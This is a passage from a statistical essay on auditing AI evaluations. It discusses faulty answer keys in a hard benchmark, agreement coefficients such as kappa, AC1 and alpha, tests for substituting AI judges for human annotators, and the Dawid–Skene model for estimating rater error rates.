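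Still, circularity is unlikely to explain most of the gain. For circularity alone to raise scores by 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions, at least 30 to 40% of the new answer keys would have to be mistakes that the models shared and the experts let through. There is also no sign that the team favoured the Qwen models, which its employer, Alibaba, develops. Qwen3-Max gained about as much as its competitors, and DeepSeek's model gained the most.

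Some of the repairs can also be checked by hand. One question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences between the two steps. The revised key is exactly 1, which follows from the formula because the two steps use identical probabilities. This change can be explained without a shared misconception. However, the original author had a point about real hardware, so the question could also be called ambiguous.

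If 26% of the questions were faulty, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the other questions and 52% on the repaired ones, while Grok 4.1 scored about 24% and 43%. Both models did much better on the repaired questions, which is what we would expect if some of the new answer keys repeated the models' answers.

But the exam's entry test would produce the same pattern. It admitted only questions that the models got wrong according to the key, so an easy question could get in if its key was wrong. Once the key is corrected, models get credit for answering that question correctly. Any wrong keys that remain among the 689 uncertain questions would widen the difference further by keeping scores low on the unrepaired part.

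The scores alone can't separate these explanations. A direct test would be to give a random sample of the repaired questions to experts who had seen neither the models' answers nor the new keys, and count how often their answers matched the new keys. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to believe that most of the gain is real but an unknown part isn't.

### From faulty keys to auditor error

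| Check | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, general audits | Samples of 200, all subjects | Objection, after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues, targeted review | Biology, chemistry and health | Objection, after the author's reply | About 18% |
| The same review, stricter rule | Biology, chemistry and health | Any one reviewer's objection | 25% |
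| FutureHouse, as reported by The Decoder | 321 in chemistry and biology | Answer incorrect or misleading, judged by published research | About 29% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, keys only | 99 in physics | Wrong or unphysical key | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues, keys and questions | 90 of the 99 | Wrong key or faulty question | 28% |
| Zhai and colleagues, inferred from scores | Text-only, all subjects | Statement or key revised | About 26% |

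These percentages measure faults in answer keys, as judged by reviewers who also make mistakes, so none of them should be taken as the value of *e*. Auditing also differs from writing a question that defeats AI models and then answering it. An auditor has an answer to examine, often with the reasoning behind it, which may make errors easier to spot, but the auditor may have much less time than the person who wrote the question.

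The entry test is another reason for caution, because it admitted questions with wrong keys and rejected thousands of sound ones that the models could answer. A team that audits a random sample of its evaluation's verdicts applies no such filter, so its experts may well be wrong less often than HLE's contributors appear to have been. Auditing only the items on which the team's AI systems disagree with a reference answer would reintroduce the filter.

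The percentages make *e* = 0 a poor assumption for questions this difficult. Even the organisers, who had reason to want a low figure, counted one question in six or seven as disputed after the authors had replied.

The pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues is closer to an audit because people judged AI output directly. Six annotators each scored 18 AI-written solutions to HLE physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the final answer was correct 93.0% of the time, and on whether the solution contained any error 85.9% of the time. The auditor disagreement rate, *r*, which is the share of doubly audited items on which the two auditors differ, was therefore 7% for the final answer and 14% for errors anywhere in the solution.

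When two people give opposite verdicts on a question that has a true verdict, one of them is wrong. The annotators' average error rate was therefore at least half of *r*, or 3.5% for final answers and 7% for errors anywhere in the solution. It could be higher, because *r* doesn't count mistakes that both people made. The pilot covered only six questions, so these figures are rough.

The 7% and 14% figures come from the same annotators and the same solutions, and differ only in the judgement the annotators had to make. Finding the exact step where a solution first went wrong was harder still, and two annotators named the same step only 43% of the time. In a recursive evaluation, experts may judge whether a number is right at one level and whether a long argument holds together at the next. A team that reuses its estimate of *e* from the first level at the second could easily be wrong by a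 factor of two.

In the main part of the same study, physicists labeled 174 solutions, and two AI models, debating each other, labeled the same ones separately. The two sets of labels differed on whether the final answer was correct in 4.4% of cases and on whether the solution contained an error in 20.7%. Assuming the physicists' mistakes were independent of the models', if the physicists misjudged whether a solution contained an error 5% of the time, the models did so about 17% of the time. If the physicists' rate was 15%, the models' rate was about 8%.

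The lead author settled the conflicts without knowing which side had proposed which label, and consulted additional AI models. These decisions matter most where the judgement is hardest. Of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, 16 have labels that depend on the lead author's decision.

Auditors can also introduce faulty keys into an audit by looking up the official answer instead of working it out. Suppose an evaluation is wrong on 5% of items, and the team checks it against keys that are wrong on 15.4%, the organisers' figure for HLE. If the errors are independent, the two would disagree on 18.9% of items, almost the same as the 18.5% that worried the team at its second level.

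## What agreement between experts reveals

A second auditor can separate the two explanations of the 18.5%. When two experts judge the same items without seeing each other's verdicts, the AI-assisted evaluation has no influence on the auditor disagreement rate, *r*. Suppose both experts err at the same rate *e*, on good and bad outputs alike, and that their errors are independent. They differ when one is wrong and the other is right, which can happen in two ways, so

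*r* = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

If the auditors err on 5% of items, *r* is 9.5%, and if they err on 15%, it is 25.5%. Disagreement on about one item in ten therefore points to a problem with the evaluation, and disagreement on one in four to a problem with the auditors.

The team can also solve for the evaluation error rate. The formula for the audit discrepancy rate, *d* = *a* + *e* − 2*ae*, rearranges to 1 − 2*d* = (1 − 2*a*)(1 − 2*e*). In the same way, the formula for *r* becomes 1 − 2*r* = (1 − 2*e*)². If the auditors are right more than half the time, 1 − 2*e* is the positive square root of 1 − 2*r*, and

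1 − 2*a* = (1 − 2*d*) / √(1 − 2*r*)

With *d* at 18.5%, the numerator is 0.63. If *r* is 9.5%, the denominator is √0.81 = 0.9, so the quotient is 0.7 and *a* is 15%. If *r* is 25.5%, the denominator is √0.49 = 0.7, so the quotient is 0.9 and *a* is 5%.

The team can detect error-prone auditors without auditing every item twice. Suppose it gives 200 of its 10,000 audited items to a second expert. The margin of sampling error on *r* is about 4 points if the true value is 9.5% and 6 points if it is 25.5%, so the team can easily tell the two cases apart. But its estimate of *a* would be less precise with the more error-prone auditors, accurate only to within about 6 points in the second case, compared with about 2 in the first.

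The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues has enough data for a rough test of this method. The pilot annotators' disagreements about whether a solution contained any error imply an expert error rate, *e*, of 7.6%. If the physicists in the main study erred as often, the two debating AI models were wrong about 15% of the time. For final answers alone, the models' estimated error rate is just under 1%. Because the pilot was so small, these estimates could easily be off by several percentage points.

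For auditors who are not equally accurate, *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) gives a more general formula that uses the agreement rate of each pair of raters. It also shows that if two of the three raters share errors, the third looks less accurate than it is. So two auditors with the same misconception would lower *r* and make the evaluation look worse.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises a solution of this kind because it contains a square root. The number of errors in a finite test must be whole, but the square root often gives a fractional number, which is a sign that the errors in that sample were not exactly independent. This matters when the goal is an exact error count for one test, but a team estimating a long-run error rate should expect small departures from independence and can allow for them with a confidence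 interval.

### Agreement beyond chance

Most studies report a coefficient instead of *r*, because two auditors who approve nearly everything will often agree even if neither reads the work. Cohen's kappa, the most common coefficient for two raters, discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₐ is the share of items on which the raters agree, or 1 − *r*. The chance term, *p*ₑ, is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. If one rater passes a share *p*₁ of the items and the other passes *p*₂, then *p*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals that expected by chance.

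Suppose two auditors agree on 90.5% of items. If each passes half of them, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.405 / 0.5 = 0.81. If each passes 95%, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, the same as their actual agreement, so kappa is 0. Landis and Koch's widely used scale labels 0.81 "almost perfect" and 0 "poor". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary.

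A kappa of 0 can have very different causes. Suppose every output is good and each auditor wrongly rejects a random 5%. Each is right 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of items, and kappa is 0. Now suppose half the outputs are bad and each auditor approves a random 95% without reading anything. Agreement and kappa are the same, but each auditor is wrong half the time. The formula for *r* gives an *e* of 5% for both pairs, which is far too low for the inattentive pair, whose errors fall almost entirely on bad outputs.

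Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, missing verdicts and ordered ratings such as 1 to 5. It is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. When two auditors have the same pass rate and judge many items, alpha and kappa are nearly equal, so alpha has the same weakness as kappa.

For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students in political science, separately classified 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. They agreed on 88% of verdicts about whether a text concerned fiscal policy, and alpha was 0.73. They agreed slightly more often, 90% of the time, on whether a text concerned commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37 because few of the texts were about commercial issues.

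Skewed labels lower kappa, but that is not enough reason to dismiss a low value. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) found that annotators of Indonesian conversations agreed 70% of the time, while Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, was 0.09. The paper attributes the low kappa to the 79–80% of items that most annotators marked as satisfactory, and denies that the annotators were working at random. But annotators who assigned the same mix of labels at random would have agreed about 67% of the time, so 70% agreement is hardly evidence that they were reading closely.

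### Comparing coefficients between levels

The mix of good and bad outputs will probably change from one level to the next, and kappa will change with it. The table shows the values expected in large samples. Every row except the last assumes that auditors have the same error rate on good and bad outputs. The final column shows Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| Auditors | Good outputs | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
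|---|---|---|---|---|
| Err on 5% | 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Err on 5% | 95% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Err on 5% | 100% | 90.5% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Err on 15% | 50% | 74.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Err on 15% | 95% | 74.5% | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Approve a random 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 0 | 0.90 |

Suppose that at the first level 95% of outputs are good and auditors err on 5% of items, while at the second level half of outputs are good and auditors err on 15% of items. Kappa rises from 0.45 to 0.49. A team that relied on kappa would conclude that its auditors had become slightly more consistent, although their error rate had tripled.

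AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two possible verdicts and an average pass rate of π, that term is 2π(1 − π), which never exceeds 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains. As the labels become more lopsided, AC1's chance term shrinks while kappa's grows. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) adopted AC1 for this reason, after kappa fell toward zero in groups of search results where nearly every document had the same label.

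In the example with two levels, AC1 falls from 0.89 to 0.49, which is the right direction, but it still depends on the mix of outputs. For auditors who err on 15% of items, AC1 falls from 0.63 to 0.49 when the share of good outputs drops from 95% to 50%. The auditors who approve things without reading them also score 0.90. AC1 runs higher than kappa on skewed data, so the Landis–Koch labels do not carry over to it, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns.

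It is safer to compare *r* itself between levels and to report the auditors' pass rates beside it. A very high pass rate is a reason to check whether the auditors can recognise a bad output at all. Some researchers already report several measures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), for example, reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together because safety labels are often one-sided.

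### When an AI judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other

Researchers often test an AI judge by comparing how often it agrees with people to how often people agree with one another. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a paper on summarising meetings, treats agreement between humans as the ceiling and a judge that reaches it as performing at human level. If errors are independent, it is fair to say that such a judge performs at human level, but not to treat agreement between humans as a ceiling.

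If experts err on 15% of items, two of them agree on 74.5%. A perfect judge would agree with an expert whenever the expert was right, which is 85% of the time. Judges of other quality fall in between or below:

| Judge's error rate | Agreement with one expert |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 5% | 81.5% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 15% | 74.5% |
| 20% | 71% |

A judge that agrees with experts only as often as they agree with each other has the same error rate as they do, which here is 15%. The two error rates match for any *e*, because setting *d* equal to *r* in the formula for *a* gives *a* = *e*. Matching the experts is therefore good news when they are nearly always right, but much less so when they are wrong on one item in seven. The running example shows why the comparison is still useful. In both cases, the evaluation agrees with an auditor on 81.5% of items, which is more often than the experts agree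 with each other if *e* is 15%, but much less often if *e* is 5%.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) used a more suitable benchmark, how well one person's answers match everyone's pooled answers on average, and noted that a model might still exceed it. AI judges sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels and with an AI pipeline on 95.7%. If the labels meet the formula's assumptions, the experts erred about 4% of the time and the pipeline about 0.5%. If agreement with the pipeline had been above about 96%, the formula would have given a negative error rate. The assumptions would then have been false, most likely because the experts and the pipeline made some of the same errors.

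When people often disagree, an AI judge can agree with them as well as they agree with each other and still make many errors. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators rated 168 images. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.53 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, and the AI judge's agreement with each annotator was between 0.53 and 0.58. The paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth human would not make the measurement more reliable. That is plausible, but any two of the annotators gave the same rating only 58% of the time, so matching a fifth human is a low standard.

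Experts are more likely to be right when they agree, so it helps to look at those items separately. If experts and judge all err independently on 15% of items, two agreeing experts are right 97% of the time, and the judge should match them on about 83% of the items where they agree. The image judge passes a similar check, since its kappa rose to 0.73 when it was compared with the majority rating instead of one person's.

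*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI judge that labeled how chatbots responded when users challenged them. One of its tasks was to label whether a chatbot had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts, so the judge looked about as reliable as a person. But where the two experts agreed, the judge gave the same label only 44.9% of the time. When the team reduced the four labels to two (kept or dropped the claim), the match rose to 85.2%.

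The 44.9% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. The judge agreed with the first expert on 70.9% of 320 responses, and the second expert labeled 100 of these. The two experts agreed on 69 of the 100, and the judge matched them on about 31 of those 69, or 44.9%. Even if the judge agreed with the first expert on all 31 responses where the experts disagreed, it matched that expert on at most 62 of the 100, and therefore on at least 75% of the other 220. Either the judge did much worse on the responses that both experts labeled, or the figures were calculated differently. The kappas are similar and don't show this discrepancy.

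### What high and low agreement can mean

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) proposes grading research questions by whether later papers answered them. Two human raters and five AI models each read abstracts for 90 astronomy questions and chose one of four outcomes, from "answered" to "not addressed". Human agreement was extremely low, at only 41–44% of labels (kappa 0.17). Two recent models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed on 67 of the 90 questions (kappa 0.60).

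All five models agreed with the professional annotation team about as well as the other human did, or better, with kappas from 0.17 to 0.26. By the usual parity test, they were good judges. Mao concludes, more sensibly, that the four outcomes were too loosely defined for anyone to apply reliably. The other human was not an expert, so the 0.17 does not measure agreement between two experts. But replacing that rater would not change the low agreement between the professionals and the models.

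The agreement between the models does not show that they were right and the humans wrong, because models can share habits of judgement. Another pair of models reached a kappa of 0.71 largely because both hardly used two of the four labels. Mao also tried a check that needs no human verdict, giving one judge the evidence for a different question. The judge found that later science had taken up the question in 74% of cases with the right evidence and 20% with the wrong evidence. The difference shows that the judge was responding to the evidence, but it should have rejected the pairings in that 20%.

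At the other extreme, human agreement can be so high that human noise cannot explain a judge's discrepancies. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from a small language model on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers often measure agreement on numerical scores with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters. Tiwari reports an ICC(2,k) of 0.996. This version measures the reliability of the raters' average and counts it as a discrepancy if one rater is consistently more generous than another.

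An average of nine scores can be reliable even when the individual scores are not. If a single rater's ICC were 0.5, the ICC of nine raters' average would be 0.9. Here the individual raters also agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. Two AI judges, both small models that run on a local computer, had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human average. Random error in that average would have lowered a perfect judge's correlation to about 0.998 at worst.

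The judges were highly consistent with themselves. One gave exactly the same score three times running to 97.3% of the answers, but its scores averaged 23 points higher than the human raters' scores. Such close agreement between the human raters is unusual on a 100-point scale, and nine people can share a bias. Still, if the raters worked independently, as the paper reports, human inconsistency cannot explain the judges' poor results. The result is only weak evidence about larger and newer models.

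Agreement also depends on which items the team picks. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five subject experts, all with doctorates, for two of their classification tasks. For each task, the experts classified the 10 texts on which 13 language models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the high-agreement texts and 60% on the low-agreement texts. The three doctoral students showed the same drop.

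If each text had one true verdict and the experts' errors were independent, this would mean that their error rate rose from about 3.5% to about 28%. Nakamura and colleagues instead attribute this to texts or coding rules that allowed more than one reasonable answer. In audit terms, many of these items were defective. The best evidence for this is that when the students reclassified the same texts under clearer rules in another task, alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that gain may have come from seeing the texts a second time, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

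A rise in *r* therefore doesn't prove that the auditors have become less careful or competent. The team can rewrite the criterion for a "correct" verdict and have new auditors judge the same items. If *r* falls sharply, much of the earlier disagreement came from the wording. The team should also expect a high *r* whenever it audits mainly items on which its models disagree, and shouldn't use that figure as the auditors' error rate on ordinary items.

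### Tests for replacing a human annotator

Comparing two agreement figures by eye doesn't establish how close they need to be. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The test needs at least three human annotators and typically 50 to 100 items that all of them have labeled.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it measures how well the AI judge's label and the omitted annotator's label each match the labels of the remaining annotators. If two experts mark an answer "correct", the omitted expert marks it "incorrect" and the judge marks it "correct", the judge is closer on that item. When the judge and the omitted expert are equally close, the item counts for both.

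The researcher then computes the share of items on which the judge was at least as close as the omitted person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the judge. The judge wins against that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the greater cost of human work. The judge passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, it wins against at least half of the annotators. On nine of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

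Requiring the same people to label every item is impractical for many expert audits, because a specialist may have time for only a few long items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement, though each item still needs at least three human labels. Their AltRA-Test repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the AI judge's, and computes alpha again. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement does not lower alpha by more than a margin. For panels of three, the default margin is

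0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The margin grows as human agreement falls, because people are assumed to vary more on subjective tasks. A judge may lower alpha by up to 0.02 when human alpha is 0.8, and by up to 0.08 when it is 0.2.

This makes the test easy to pass when people hardly agree. A panel of three contains three pairs, and replacing one person changes two of them. A judge that labeled at random, with the same overall mix of labels, would reduce the agreement of those two pairs to zero, removing about two thirds of alpha. At a human alpha of 0.5, the loss is 0.33 and the margin is 0.05, so the random judge fails. At a human alpha of 0.05, the loss is 0.03 and the margin is 0.095, so it can pass. The loss equals the margin at a human alpha of about 0.13. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random judge never passed when human alpha was above 0.1 but sometimes passed when it was lower.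 They advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

On real data, 18 models given a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. One dataset, a collection of small photographs, also had reference labels, and the average human annotator matched them 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

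Both tests base their standard on the people available, so the standard changes when those people do. Suppose half the outputs are good, errors are independent and equally common on good and bad outputs, and the sample is very large. An evaluation can then pass the AltRA-Test with an error rate of up to nearly 7% if auditors err on 5% of items, and up to about 20% if they err on 15%. If auditors' error rate rose from 5% at one level to 15% at the next, an evaluation whose own error rate rose from 6% to 18% could pass at both.

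## Estimating everyone's error rates with the Dawid–Skene model

The formula for *r* assumes that both auditors have the same error rate, and that this rate is the same for good and bad outputs. The Dawid–Skene model makes neither assumption. For every rater, human or AI, it estimates separate error rates on good and bad outputs. It also estimates the share of outputs that are good and the probability that each output is good. Choi and colleagues' correction needs the auditors' error rates as an input, but the Dawid–Skene model estimates them from the verdicts, provided each item has enough verdicts.

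Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often each clinician enters something wrong in a patient's record when nobody knows the right entry. In their example, five anaesthetists rated the fitness of 45 patients for surgery on a scale from 1 to 4. One of them rated every patient three times, so each patient had seven ratings.

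The model's category did not always match the majority rating. It placed one patient who received five 3s and two 4s in category 4. The two anaesthetists who gave the 4s rarely used that rating, and only for patients the model also placed in category 4, so the model gave a 4 from either of them a lot of weight. But the model placed only three patients in that category, which is very little evidence about how anyone uses a rating.

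In a related study, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (1980), Wilson, Williams and colleagues had ten anaesthetists judge 200 patients. They used kappa to find groups who agreed with one another. They also estimated each patient's "true" category by maximum likelihood, which let them place each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism. Kappa can't do that because it measures agreement between two raters without showing which of them is inaccurate.

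### The model

Every item belongs to a true class that nobody observes. For an audit with two possible verdicts, the classes are good outputs and bad outputs, and the share of good outputs is θ. Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that rater gives each verdict to items of each true class. An auditor who errs on 15% of good outputs and 15% of bad ones has this matrix:

| True class | Accepts | Rejects |
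|---|---|---|
| Good | 85% | 15% |
| Bad | 15% | 85% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the matrix has two unknowns, the sensitivity *s* and the share *f* of bad outputs accepted. The two error rates, 1 − *s* and *f*, can differ. The AI judge in *LazyMem* made 293 of its 294 errors by rejecting right answers, so almost all its errors would be in the top row.

The model also assumes conditional independence, which real raters often violate. This lets the team multiply the raters' probabilities together. Suppose the evaluation accepts an output and auditors 1 and 2 both reject it. The probability of this pattern is

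θ × *s*(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) + (1 − θ) × *f*(1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)

The first term is the chance that the output is good and both auditors are wrong. The second is the chance that the output is bad and the evaluation is wrong.

Multiplying these probabilities over all items gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole audit sheet for a given set of error rates. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write it for any number of classes. In slightly different notation, it is

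*L* = ∏ᵢ ∑ₖ *q*ₖ ∏ⱼ *c*ⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ)

Here *q*ₖ is the frequency of class *k*, *y*ᵢⱼ is rater *j*'s verdict on item *i*, and *c*ⱼ(*k*, *y*) is the chance that rater *j* gives verdict *y* to an item in class *k*. If rater *j* has not judged item *i*, the formula leaves out the factor for that pair. Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the class frequencies and confusion matrices that maximize *L*.

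### The EM algorithm

If the team knew which outputs were good, it could find everyone's error rates by counting. If it knew the error rates, it could calculate how likely each output is to be good. It knows neither, but it can alternate between the two calculations using the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, as Dawid and Skene did.

1. **Start.** Give each output a provisional probability μ of being good. A common choice is the share of raters who accepted it, so an output with one acceptance and two rejections starts at 1/3.
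2. **M-step.** Estimate the error rates by weighted counting. An output with μ = 1/3 counts as a third of a good output and two thirds of a bad one. A rater's sensitivity is the sum of μ over the outputs that the rater accepted, divided by the sum of μ over all outputs. The rate of wrong acceptance is the same fraction with 1 − μ in place of μ, and θ is the average of μ.
3. **E-step.** Use the new error rates and Bayes' theorem to recalculate μ for every output.
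4. **Stop.** Repeat the M-step and the E-step until the likelihood hardly changes.

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, stopped fitting the model when a round changed the likelihood measure by less than 0.000001, or after 100 rounds.

Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby and still not the best overall. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) therefore suggest running it from several starting points.

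Suppose two experts audit all 10,000 items at the second level. The evaluation errs on 5% of items, each expert errs on 15%, 80% of the outputs are good, and the counts match these rates exactly. The starting values give all three raters an equal vote, so the first M-step estimates an error rate of 12.3% for the evaluation and 14.7% for each expert. By the third round, the estimates are 7.5% and 14.5%. With more rounds, they approach the true values of 5% and 15%.

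### When two experts outvote the AI

A single E-step shows why the estimates move away from the vote. Suppose the evaluation accepts an output that both experts reject. Assume also that good and bad outputs are equally common, and that each rater has the same error rate on good outputs as on bad ones.

| | *a* = 5%, *e* = 15% | *a* = 15%, *e* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Output good, both experts wrong | 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0107 | 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0011 |
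| Output bad, evaluation wrong | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.0181 | 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0677 |
| Probability that the evaluation is right | 0.37 | 0.015 |

A majority vote would reject the output in either case and record one full error by the evaluation. The M-step records 0.63 of an error if *a* is 5% and *e* is 15%, and 0.985 if the rates are swapped.

The probability that the evaluation is right also depends on the share of outputs that are good. If 80% are good, it rises from 0.37 to 0.70 with the more error-prone experts, and from 0.015 to 0.06 with the more accurate ones. In the first case, the evaluation is more likely to be right than the two people who outvoted it.

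Raykar and colleagues show that the model is a form of weighted voting. When a rater errs equally often on good and bad outputs, the weight of each verdict is the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. That weight is 2.9 for a rater who errs 5% of the time and 1.7 for one who errs 15% of the time. Two experts who agree and each err 15% of the time have a combined weight of 3.5, slightly more than the 2.9 of an evaluation that errs 5% of the time. If the error rates are swapped, the experts outweigh the evaluation by 5.9 to 1.7. To outweigh two experts who each err 15% of the time, an evaluation would need an error rate below about 3%, if good and bad outputs are equally common.

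Weighting raters is not enough when a rater leans towards one verdict, because how much evidence that rater's verdict provides then depends on which verdict it is. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Only 20% of items belong to category 1, and the third annotator is the most accurate. The probability that the majority is right is 0.11.

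The model also helps a team decide which items to recheck. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) ranks AI judges' verdicts by risk, and one of its scores is the entropy of the Dawid–Skene probability, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.5. Both columns of the table above have a two-to-one split, so an entropy based only on the vote would be the same for each. The entropy of the model's probability is 0.95 bits (out of a possible 1) in the first column, where the probability is 0.37, and about 0.1 bits in the second, where it is 0.015, so rechecking is much more worthwhile in the first.

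### How many verdicts each item needs

With two possible verdicts, *R* raters have 2*R* error rates between them, and the share of good outputs is one more unknown. The raters can produce 2ᴿ patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies add up to 100%, so the data supply 2ᴿ − 1 independent frequencies. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, set the two counts side by side:

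| Raters per item | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

An ordinary audit falls in the row for two raters, because its only raters are the evaluation and one expert. That is why four very different sets of error rates could reproduce the same audit sheet of 10,000 items. The sets differ in how often a second auditor with the same error rates as the first would disagree with the first. The two would disagree on 25.5% of items if they err more than the evaluation, on 9.5% if the evaluation errs more than they do, on none if they never err, and on about 30% if the evaluation never errs.

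Three raters are the minimum needed to estimate everyone's error rates, and Walter and Irwig show that this holds for any number of classes. But three are not always enough. If one is an auditor who approves a random 95% of outputs without reading them, those approvals give no information about the true class, and the team is left with two useful raters and five unknowns. And if every output is good, the team can't estimate how often raters accept bad ones, however many raters it has.

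With exactly three raters, the model usually fits the frequencies perfectly, even when its assumptions are false. A fourth rater leaves six spare frequencies that the team can use to test the fit, although Walter and Irwig warn that such a test may miss violations of the assumptions.

Audits often draw two experts for each item from a larger pool, and many of those experts judge only a few items. The team can then use one confusion matrix for the whole pool. This leaves five unknowns: two rates for the evaluation, two for the experts and the share of good outputs. Since the team no longer distinguishes which expert gave which verdict, there are six possible patterns (the evaluation accepts or rejects, and none, one or both of the experts accept). These give five independent frequencies, which is again just enough to estimate the five unknowns.

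Walter and Irwig's own example has three raters. Three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and looked for thickening of the lining of the lungs. All three agreed on 91% of the men. The model nevertheless estimated that each of them missed more than a fifth of the real cases:

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly reports thickening | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
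| Misses real thickening | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Misses, if the majority is taken as the truth | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

Readers look better when scored against the majority vote than under the model, because the majority vote counts two readers who miss the same case as right. Overall agreement is high because most of the men are healthy. The model estimates that only 5.4% of them, or about 90 men, have thickening. With so few cases, the estimated miss rates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. An audit in which nearly all outputs are good will have the same trouble measuring how often anyone accepts a bad one.

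Finer rating scales need far more data. On the four-point scale, each of the five anaesthetists had 12 unknown error rates. With the three unknown class frequencies, Dawid and Skene had to estimate 63 unknowns from ratings of 45 patients. Walter and Irwig expect such estimates to be very unstable except in very large samples. Dawid and Skene tested how stable theirs were by leaving out some of the raters and patients.

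Some researchers use the model with too few raters and compensate with other information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* used only two AI classifiers to label code comments that mentioned AI. It took starting values for the class frequencies and confusion matrices from 400 human labels, and added a mild assumption that the classifiers were usually right. This is a reasonable way to get labels, but the estimated error rates depend heavily on the starting values and the added assumption, because many solutions fit two raters' verdicts about equally well. The 400 human labels may also contain errors.

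### Two solutions that are mirror images

Even with enough raters, the likelihood has two equally high peaks. Suppose that 80% of outputs are good, the evaluation is right 95% of the time and the experts are right 85% of the time. Swapping the names of the two classes gives a second solution, in which 20% of outputs are good, the evaluation is wrong 95% of the time and the experts are wrong 85% of the time. Both solutions give every pattern of verdicts the same probability, so more data cannot distinguish between them. Statisticians call this *label switching*.

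To choose a solution, the team has to assume something about the raters, usually that they do better than chance. For a single rater, this means accepting good outputs more often than bad ones, so that sensitivity plus specificity exceeds 1. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. The assumption that raters do better than chance is usually safe for specialists judging work in their own field, but it could fail on questions designed to mislead, where most experts may give the same wrong answer.

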